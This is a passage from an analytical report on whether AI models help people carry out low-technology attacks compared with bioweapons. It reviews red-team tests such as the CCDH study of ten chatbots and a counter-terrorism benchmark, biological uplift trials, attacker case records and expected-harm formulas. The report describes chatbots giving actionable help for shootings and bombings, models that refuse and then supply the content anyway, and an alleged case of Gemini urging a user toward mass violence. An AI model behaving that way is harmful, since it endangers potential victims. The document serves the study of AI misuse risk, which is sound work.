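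AI might also make people more willing to attack. If it raised W by 20 per cent, every kind of attack would become 20 per cent more common, which is a larger increase than perfect advice could produce for a simple attack when K is 0.9. Amodei thinks that "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions linked to heavy chatbot use, shows that models can have a powerful psychological influence. But he is writing about propaganda, and having a delusion is very different from deciding to kill strangers.

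The RAND commentary is more sceptical about remote persuasion, but it was written before people could hold long private conversations with an AI model. Such a model might also talk somebody out of violence. Willingness has more room to rise than any other factor, and the evidence about it is the poorest.

Other effects would reduce the danger. Someone who asks a commercial AI model for help leaves a record that the developer may notice, so using AI could lower E while raising K. Attackers also adapt to their circumstances, as Cox emphasises. If AI makes one method easier, some of the people who use that method will have switched from another, so the total number of attacks will rise by less than the number using that method.

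AI could make an attack much more likely to succeed by helping modestly with several factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that small decreases in several factors had a large combined effect on its estimates of risk from cyberattacks, and the same arithmetic applies to increases. If AI raised three of the four factors by 20 per cent each, success would become 73 per cent more likely.

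A small increase in the number of successful attacks can also matter if there are enough attacks. Suppose that simple attacks of all kinds kill 5,000 people a year. If 11 per cent more of them succeeded and each was as deadly as before, another 550 people would die each year. Recorded food tampering kills an average of about ten people a year, excluding the cult killings, so the same increase would add about one death. Even if the true toll is six times higher, it would add about seven. The argument from large numbers therefore gives AI developers much more reason to worry about guns, vehicles and explosives than about poisoned food.

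## Tests of what AI models add

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AI makes people better at carrying out simple attacks. Researchers have tested whether chatbots will help with such attacks, and in late 2025 most of the popular ones did. In trials of biological tasks, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, but it did not clearly help them finish a long sequence of laboratory work. People still disagree about how much advice can raise the chance that a poisoning or a vehicle attack succeeds.

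### Refusal, accuracy and uplift

A misuse test can measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether its answers are accurate, or whether people do better with the model than without it. A model's result on one measure may not predict its results on the others. It may answer every question but get the answers wrong, give correct answers that people could have found in a minute with a search engine, or refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

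Developers can change how often a model refuses without changing what it knows. Uplift usually requires an answer that is both forthcoming and correct, so refusals limit how much uplift a model can provide. Uplift also depends on the user and the user's other tools, so even a forthcoming, correct answer may not help.

The word itself causes some of the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it does not specify how a study works, what quantity the study estimates, or in which direction the effect goes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give it a precise meaning, as a ratio:

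U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test the AI model alone, people using the model, and people using ordinary tools such as search engines. Testing the model alone shows whether users contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. They complain that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful content, usually stops once the content appears and rarely includes a baseline.

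Their ratio, U, can't rise much for simple harms. If 80 per cent of people can do something with a search engine, U can't exceed 1.25. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect, but AI can't raise the success rate fivefold on a task that more than a fifth of people already manage. A developer who looked only for fivefold effects would therefore judge AI help with almost any simple attack to be safe, even if it added many victims.

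### Ten chatbots and 18 violent scenarios

The best-known test of AI help with ordinary violence measured whether chatbots were willing to give it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published the test in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* gives the total as 720 responses, which is 72 per chatbot.

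The chatbots gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses, which is about 55 of the roughly 86 discouraging responses in the test. The other nine chatbots must therefore have averaged about 5 per cent.

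Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller ones would be weak evidence, because each chatbot faced only 18 scenarios and its answers within a scenario are related. Gizmodo described the findings as limited in "scope and statistical rigor", and that criticism seems right for any ranking of the chatbots in the middle.

The test partly shows how reliably models comply with usage policies, which the policies alone can't show. Anthropic's policy forbids help with violence, and its model usually but not always complied.

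OpenAI objected that the study was flawed. Both OpenAI and Google said they had introduced new models since the tests, according to Engadget. Newer models don't invalidate tests of older ones, but they make the percentages a poor guide to what chatbots do a year later. OpenAI's objection is stronger if people use the study to measure danger than if they use it to measure chatbots' willingness to help. A company whose chatbot helps an apparent 13-year-old plan a shooting has a problem with its safeguards, whether or not the help is useful.

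CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, drew a stronger conclusion, writing that a chatbot can help turn a passing idea into an "actionable plan" in a few minutes, according to Security Management. The test can't establish that, because the users were researchers with prepared scenarios and nobody compared their plans with those of people who had only a search engine. Some of the assistance was information that anyone can look up, such as a public address. An attacker who already had that information would gain nothing from it except perhaps encouragement, a separate effect that the test didn't measure either.

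The scenarios Security Management lists are shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings. None involves poison, so the results are only indirect evidence about food tampering.

### A benchmark with a baseline

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a model adds. In July the London not-for-profit published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts, each a single question with no follow-up. The organisation also ran automated web searches on the same subjects and graded how far a model's answer went beyond what a competent person would find by searching.

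The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time and gave "usable uplift" in about a third of all responses. In the remaining tenth or so, they did not fully refuse but added nothing useful beyond what a web search would give. In 15 per cent of responses, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so someone counting refusals carelessly would class those responses as safe.

"Usable uplift" here is a grade given to a piece of text. It is a better measure than CCDH's because it has a baseline, but no one tried to use the answers. It would not count as uplift as Vaccaro and colleagues use the term, which requires comparing people with and without the model.

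The overall figures also depend on the choice of models. Most of the 27 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and somebody had removed the safety training from two of them. Those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, excluding these two would raise the rate of full refusals to about 61 per cent. Claude was again among the safest models.

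Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative floor because it asked single questions, only in English, about 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has identified. That is a fair claim about models' willingness to help, since real users can ask again, but it is less convincing about uplift, because real users also misunderstand good advice and fail to act on it. The organisation has some interest in an alarming result, since it wants developers to treat terrorism as a separate category of safety testing and offers to help them do so.

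Its most useful finding for the dispute about CBRN may be that the models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about several simpler weapons. This supports critics who say that developers concentrate on the most recognisable threats. It also counts against the version of their argument that says a harm must be in a company's safety framework to get strong safeguards, because most frameworks leave out explosives and the models still refused most requests about them.

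### Trials of biological uplift

Researchers have done the most to measure human uplift where the feared harm is greatest. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the models dated from the summer of 2023. The study is therefore now mainly of historical interest.

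Anthropic later ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to have reported such a trial by July 2025, and that each group had just eight to ten people. In April 2026, Anthropic listed two biological uplift trials in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview.

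*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

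Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

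The participants with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show manual work that is hard to describe in text.

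A trial of computer-based work gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, the value for no effect). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

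The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Much of the fourfold improvement may therefore come from people passing on a model's answer, sometimes after making it worse. That can be enough for a written problem, but in a laboratory a person still had to do the experiment, because the models of 2025 could not.

Lack of manual skill only partly explains the weak laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had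 used a combination that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent.

The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might well find a larger effect. The researchers can't tell how many of the people who chose wrongly would have failed in the lab anyway. In a pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), only one more person succeeded with ChatGPT than without it, so the pilot doesn't settle the question.

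Companies have made safety decisions without waiting for better trials. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Such caution under uncertainty is easier to justify for a possible pandemic than for a poisoning.

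### The missing trial of simple attacks

No comparable human trial of low-technology harm seems to be public. The tests compare people with and without AI only in biology, and for ordinary violence they examine what models write.

| Test | Subject | What the researchers measured | People compared with and without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | Shootings, stabbings, assassinations, bombings | Willingness to help | No |
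| Tech Against Terrorism | Terrorist misuse | Willingness, and content beyond a web search | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy of answers | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Biology in a laboratory | Completion of physical tasks | Yes |

The gap comes partly from how researchers define the subject. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, for example, limits its tests to CBRN weapons and to scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, which rules out bombings and most food tampering. Tests with these limits produce no evidence about either, and readers may mistake the lack of evidence for a finding that AI adds nothing.

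Critics of the focus on CBRN can show that chatbots have been willing to discuss violence, but they have no measurement of how much this helps attackers. Brobst's argument that AI could compensate for incompetence and poor logistics is plausible but untested. Evidence that some attackers have used chatbots doesn't show how much the chatbots helped, because those attackers might have managed just as well without them.

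Defenders of the CBRN focus argue that AI adds little to simple attacks because people can already learn how to carry them out. Nobody has measured how well people do at such attacks without AI either, and the laboratory trial suggests that unaided performance is hard to guess. Only 6.6 per cent of novices completed the trial's core tasks without AI, far fewer than the researchers had expected, but many more than expected managed one of those tasks, keeping cells alive.

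That task is perhaps the closest in these trials to a simple procedure. Without AI, 55 per cent of participants succeeded at it, and with AI 69 per cent did, an increase of about a quarter. If knowledge played the same part in simple attacks, AI would add more than the 11 per cent that perfect advice adds when 90 per cent of attackers already know enough, but far less than a hundredfold. This is weak evidence, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and growing cells is very different from attacking people. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, which could matter to an impatient attacker even if the final success rate didn't change.

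Which of the two large trials is more relevant depends on why simple attacks fail. If they mostly fail through bad planning, the computer-based trial is more relevant, because a model can write a plan for a person to copy. If they mostly fail because attackers lose their nerve, can't get what they need or get caught, neither trial is very relevant. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and their volunteers had permission to be there, so of the four factors in a successful attack, their trial could measure only knowledge.

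### Whether such a trial could be safe

Researchers could not ethically ask volunteers to attempt a real attack, so a trial would need a substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend safe "proxy" tasks that resemble the harmful one in relevant respects. For attacks that depend mostly on planning, researchers might ask people to organise a complicated but lawful event in an unfamiliar city on a fixed budget. They could then compare groups with and without AI on how many of their plans would work and how quickly they made them.

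A proxy is useful only if it predicts the thing it replaces, and nobody can check that directly here. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that success at one safe task predicts success at other, similar ones. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of an adequate standard, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other task. Even a proxy that met this standard would leave out fear, secrecy and the intention to hurt people. Researchers might learn something about logistics from a test in which people organise an event, but they would learn almost nothing about whether a person would go through with a murder.

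Researchers could make the task more realistic by having volunteers write attack plans that experts grade and then lock away, as in the biological planning trials. This seems harder to justify for simple attacks. Participants in the laboratory trial worked on separate tasks that they never combined into a complete process, and they would have needed a laboratory to do much with what they had learned. A poisoning study would lack these safeguards, because a simple attack has fewer steps to separate and a volunteer who learned to plan one well might need nothing else.

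Ethical oversight would reduce the risk. An ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and experts in biosecurity, virology and national security authorised its publication after considering the dangers. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes review studies before they begin and keep sensitive protocols in restricted archives. Reviewers would probably approve a lawful planning task, but they should probably reject a study in which volunteers drafted plans for poisonings, because a safer study could teach nearly as much.

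Trials of simple attacks may also need more participants. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 75 people in each group to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 25 per cent. It needs about 325 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 90 per cent, which is the kind of effect one would expect if most people could already do the task. Small trials that find no significant difference would therefore give almost no reassurance about simple attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing instead whether any effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance.

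METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and more than a year's work for a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A planning trial should be cheaper per person because it would need no laboratory. METR considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money and suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

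Keeping AI away from the control group would be hard too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists ways a control group can become contaminated. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on their laboratory's devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using some AI. The risk would be much greater in a planning task that people did over several weeks on their own computers, and any AI use by the control group would make AI look less useful than it was.

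## Recorded use of AI by attackers

Some attackers have consulted chatbots before simple attacks, but none of the cases described here shows that AI changed the outcome. Police have confirmed that the man who caused a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas used ChatGPT to plan it. Claims that other people used chatbots come mainly from prosecutors and undecided lawsuits. None of the cases involves using AI to contaminate food for many people, though someone may have tried.

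| Case | Harm | Best-supported fact about AI | Main question in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, January 2025 | 7 people slightly hurt | The attacker asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms | Whether the answers helped him |
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | 2 killed, 6 wounded | OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT answered factual questions | Whether those answers amounted to help with the attack |
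| Alleged poisoning in North Carolina, 2025 | 1 man ill | Police reportedly found that his wife had researched drugs with ChatGPT | Whether anybody poisoned him |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, February 2026 | 8 killed, about two dozen injured | OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier | Whether ChatGPT helped, and whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack |

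### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Police searched his devices and found that he had used ChatGPT and other generative AI to help plan the attack. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped somebody build a particular device.

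The published evidence shows that Livelsberger asked about explosives, firearms and the law, but not which answers he used or how much he already knew. Because he died, no criminal trial will examine these questions.

For *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter put Livelsberger's 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 of them in under eight minutes. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI made the same point and added that ChatGPT had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

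If Maynard is right, ChatGPT mainly saved Livelsberger some time. He asked his questions about five days before the explosion, so he could probably have spent a few hours with a search engine instead. Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that easier access still matters, because it makes people more likely to use information that is already public. That is plausible for somebody with no training and little patience, but Livelsberger's case is a poor test of it because he was a special forces soldier with several days to spare.

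A police review in November 2025 repeated that Livelsberger had used AI in his planning. It also found that the explosion could have caused mass casualties, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). That finding does not show how much AI contributed to the attack.

### Florida State University

In the Florida case, prosecutors and OpenAI mostly disagree about how to describe what ChatGPT did. Prosecutors say it advised the accused gunman on weapons and on when and where to attack (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal.

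Both descriptions could be accurate, because a factual answer to an innocent-looking question can still help someone plan a murder. A trial could establish what the man asked and what he did afterwards, but it would be much harder to show what he would have done without the answers.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

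OpenAI's vice president for global policy confirmed part of what happened before the attack in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it and shut it down for breaking the usage policy. They did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for doing so.

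Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed its reporting criteria to cover users who do not mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the original account under the new criteria.

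*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September, after seven families had sued in April. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations had influenced the decision and called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had taken part in it.

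Outsiders have had little chance to check these claims. British Columbia's government asked OpenAI for the chat records, and the company refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy regulator also ordered OpenAI to provide documents about the case, and the company challenged the order in court (The Brandon Sun, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

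On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the order excludes those about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked the court to withhold. This is a sensible precaution, but those passages bear most directly on whether ChatGPT gave useful help. The court has not decided whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, and the police investigation is still open.

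ChatGPT might have helped Van Rootselaar prepare, and OpenAI might separately have missed a chance to stop her. In its lawsuit, British Columbia focuses on the missed chance and argues that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. This could be true even if she learned nothing from ChatGPT.

Of the four factors in a successful attack, the province's argument concerns escaping notice, not knowledge. AI can expose an attacker as well as help one. Using a commercial chatbot brought Van Rootselaar to a company's attention eight months before she killed anyone, which reading a library book would not have done. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report, so the value of this lost opportunity is uncertain.

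### An alleged poisoning at home

The poisoning lawsuit of November 2026 concerns one intended victim, a North Carolina man who alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" his estranged wife's attempt to poison him. The radio station 92.7 KTOM (2026) summarised reports by larger news organisations in *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*. Its summary is a weak source for the details, but it separates the allegations from the outcome of the criminal case.

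The man fell ill in July 2025 after having drinks at home, and later found a handwritten note that mentioned drugs and ChatGPT. Police reportedly found that his wife had used the chatbot to research dangerous drugs. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination but dropped the charges in April 2026 because they could not prove that she had taken any overt step to carry out a poisoning. She now faces no charges. OpenAI says it banned the user and cooperated with the police.

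Nobody has therefore established that a poisoning took place, let alone that AI caused one. If a court accepted every allegation, the case would be a domestic poisoning, like most of those in Dalziel's inventory. If AI increased every kind of poisoning by the same percentage, most of the additional cases would also be domestic. These would be serious crimes, but they would not meet any severity threshold for catastrophic harm.

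### Encouragement and delusion

Some lawsuits focus more on a chatbot's alleged influence on a person's beliefs than on any information it supplied. If these claims are right, AI can affect whether someone decides to hurt people.

In a Connecticut case described by Fortune (2025), a man killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had affirmed his false beliefs that she was watching him and had tried to poison him. The publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing her. They are better evidence that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions than that it led him to murder.

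A lawsuit against Google describes a case closer to mass harm. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the allegation that Google's chatbot, Gemini, directed a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. The man died without carrying out the attack. If the allegation is true, Gemini urged a vulnerable user towards mass violence, which would be an alarming failure.

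These cases are a poor guide to how often chatbots influence people in this way, because families who sue after a death have no reason to sue when a disturbed person's conversations end harmlessly or when a chatbot talks somebody out of violence. Lawsuits therefore can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce violence overall.

### Extremist groups

Organised groups have also experimented with AI. According to Breaking Defense, Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools and trained supporters in person. So far it has used AI most often for propaganda, but some members have consulted AI about bombs and remote-controlled vehicles. The article also cites a study that found that Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group, has used AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices.

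This is good evidence that the groups are interested in AI, because they would be unlikely to train people to use something they thought was useless. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because both groups were killing large numbers of people with guns and bombs before ChatGPT existed, and a report that they now use AI doesn't show whether their attacks have become more frequent or deadlier.

### What developers see

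AI companies can observe misuse that never reaches the police or the courts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Shootings, arson and poisoning are not among the seven areas.

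The section on conventional weapons matters to the argument about CBRN because it shows an AI developer investigating misuse that involves weapons outside that category. Three of its six cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. They included work on a guided rocket, a swarm of armed drones, a proposed system to intercept torpedoes, and software for choosing which air defences to suppress. One of the Russian cases involved buying equipment for military customers, and one of the Chinese cases involved gathering intelligence on foreign weapons.

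Anthropic has also added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and has begun testing how well its models can help with conventional weapons and locating people from fragments of information. This makes it harder to argue that developers ignore everything outside CBRN and cyberattacks. But the cases are very different from low-technology harm, because the people building weapons already had technical expertise and access to hardware, and wanted a cheap substitute for software engineers.

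Even with that help, their success was limited or unclear. The group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that it deployed a working weapon. The drone team had tested its software only in simulation and on some real components.

The five biological cases are more ambiguous. All involved working scientists. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm, but it is concerned that their research could serve either medicine or weapons, that some of it was linked to governments, and that they had hidden their location or identity to get access to Claude. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. The company sees the cases as evidence that such research is happening, but not that AI is about to enable a biological attack.

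The report documents neither a would-be bioterrorist nor a would-be poisoner. This absence is less of a problem for people who worry about biological weapons, since their argument has always rested on rare events with few precedents. Critics who point to frequent, ordinary attacks should expect more evidence in records of actual use.

Anthropic's best evidence that AI makes individuals more capable comes from cyberattacks. The company describes lone operators who sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required several skilled people. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. A chatbot can't carry out the physical steps of a poisoning, so these cases are little help in estimating how much AI would add to food tampering.

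### What the company reports would miss

A lone attacker may give a developer few warning signs. A short conversation about a simple method can look like curiosity, research for a novel or a parent's safety question. One of the scientists in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, whereas the Las Vegas newspaper's list of Livelsberger's questions had 22 entries. McMahill doubted that anything could have flagged those questions before the explosion.

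Developers catch some individuals, as OpenAI's ban of Van Rootselaar shows, but they might not write about them publicly. Anthropic says it chose its "most notable and novel" cases, not typical ones. In its biology section, it adds that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and that it reports on people who conceal their aims. Someone who openly asked how to poison strangers might lose an account within minutes and never appear in a public report, because the case would not be new.

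A developer can also monitor only its own models. Some of the people in Anthropic's report also used other companies' systems, or ran a model on their own computers, where no company could monitor them. Simple questions don't require the best model, so a poisoner has less reason than a weapons engineer to use a closely monitored one. For all these reasons, the lack of poisoners in Anthropic's report is only weak evidence that poisoners don't use AI.

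Totals would be more informative than selected cases. Anthropic did something like this for biology when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search for plans to hurt people could show how many users raise the subject and how few of them seem serious.

### Why chat logs can't measure the effect of AI

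Police find chat logs partly because they now look for them. Investigators in Las Vegas obtained 62 search warrants and examined phone data, bank records and social media. As more people use chatbots in daily life, more attackers will have used them too, whether or not the answers helped with the attack.

Suppose there are 100 attacks each year and the attackers use chatbots to plan half of them, but gain nothing from it. Police who searched every device would find 50 attacks linked to AI. If that share later rose to 80 per cent, they would find 80. Newspapers could accurately report a 60 per cent rise in AI-linked attacks even though the total number of attacks hadn't changed.

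Other gaps in the record make AI use look rarer than it is. A poisoner's use of AI is more likely to go unrecorded than a gunman's. Police know at once that a shooting is a crime, and they often have the culprit's phone. They may not suspect a crime after a poisoning. Officials in Oregon blamed poor hygiene for about a year, and without a suspect, police have no chats to search.

Lawsuits are also a biased source. Bond counted more than 30 against AI companies before the September filings, most of them about ChatGPT, which could reflect ChatGPT's popularity as much as its safety. Families can sue a rich company that keeps records, but they would find it much harder to sue over a free model run on the attacker's own laptop.

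The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the same attacker without AI. The earlier model of a successful attack gives a rough idea of how often AI would have made the difference. If K is the proportion of willing people with access who would know enough without AI, and perfect advice raises that proportion to 1, then:

share of successful AI-assisted attacks that would otherwise have failed = (1 − K) / 1 = 1 − K

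AI made the difference in one successful attack in ten if K is 0.9, and in almost three-quarters if K is 0.27, the lower figure that counts planning skill as a kind of knowledge. The chat logs could look identical in both cases, because someone who needed the advice may ask the same questions as someone who merely found it convenient.

For a biological weapon, with K at 0.01, the share would be 99 per cent. Real advice is imperfect, which lowers all of these figures but does not remove the contrast between them. A single confirmed case of a novice who made and released a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would be strong evidence of uplift, while a hundred shootings in which the gunman had consulted a chatbot might not be.

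## Estimates of expected harm compared with bioweapons

Expected harm puts attacks that differ in frequency and severity on one scale. If AI helped a hundred gunmen and only one bioterrorist, the bioterrorist could still cause most of the extra deaths. On current estimates, an AI system that made it much easier for individuals to start an epidemic would add far more expected deaths than any likely rise in food tampering. The comparison with terrorism as a whole is closer and depends on probabilities that nobody can check.

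*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as a common measure for different kinds of AI misuse:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks each year, P is the probability that an attack succeeds, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. For biological attacks, the paper works out P but gives no values for N or H. The paper shows that the same formula can apply to two kinds of misuse, but it doesn't show which does more harm.

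N and H are also the hardest parts to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a similar formula, and its experts disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But if experts can't agree on these quantities for cybercrime, which is common, they are unlikely to agree on them for biological attacks, which are very rare.

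### Why contagion changes the comparison

A poisoner can hurt only the people who consume the contaminated product, but the victims of a biological attack may infect others. If an attack infects n people directly and each case infects R more on average, then:

total cases = n × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …)

When R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and n initial cases lead to a total of n / (1 − R). For instance, 100 initial cases with an R of 0.5 lead to 200 cases in all. When R is above 1, the outbreak grows until immunity or public health measures bring R down. With an R of 2, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection.

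A chemical poison does not spread from person to person (R = 0), so the size of the attack depends on how much contaminated food people eat before somebody notices. Once shops and households have thrown the food away, nobody else falls ill, whereas an epidemic has no equivalent of a recall.

Contagion matters more to expected harm than whether the weapon is biological. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. Righetti doubts that small biological attacks could ever add up to much, because reaching 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed more than 100 people, and society would probably strengthen its defences after the first few. The same reasoning applies well to food tampering, but not to guns and explosives, which terrorists use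 to kill thousands of people a year despite governments' efforts to stop them.

Contagion also gives biological harm a heavy tail. If epidemics ten times as deadly are exactly ten times as rare, those that kill between 1 million and 10 million people add as much to expected harm as those that kill between 10,000 and 100,000. If epidemics ten times as deadly are less than ten times as rare, the largest epidemics contribute the most to expected harm.

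In Righetti's comparison of studies and forecasts, most of the estimates put the average toll of an epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. More than half of the average harm therefore seems to come from epidemics far deadlier than COVID-19.

### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

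Righetti, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models one narrow danger. An individual or a group of up to five people makes and releases a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Like the earlier model of a successful attack, this one multiplies its factors together. The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with figures in brackets where AI changes them.

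| Factor | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (40%) | 1% (11%) | 0.1% (1%) |
| Share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, including the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.02) |
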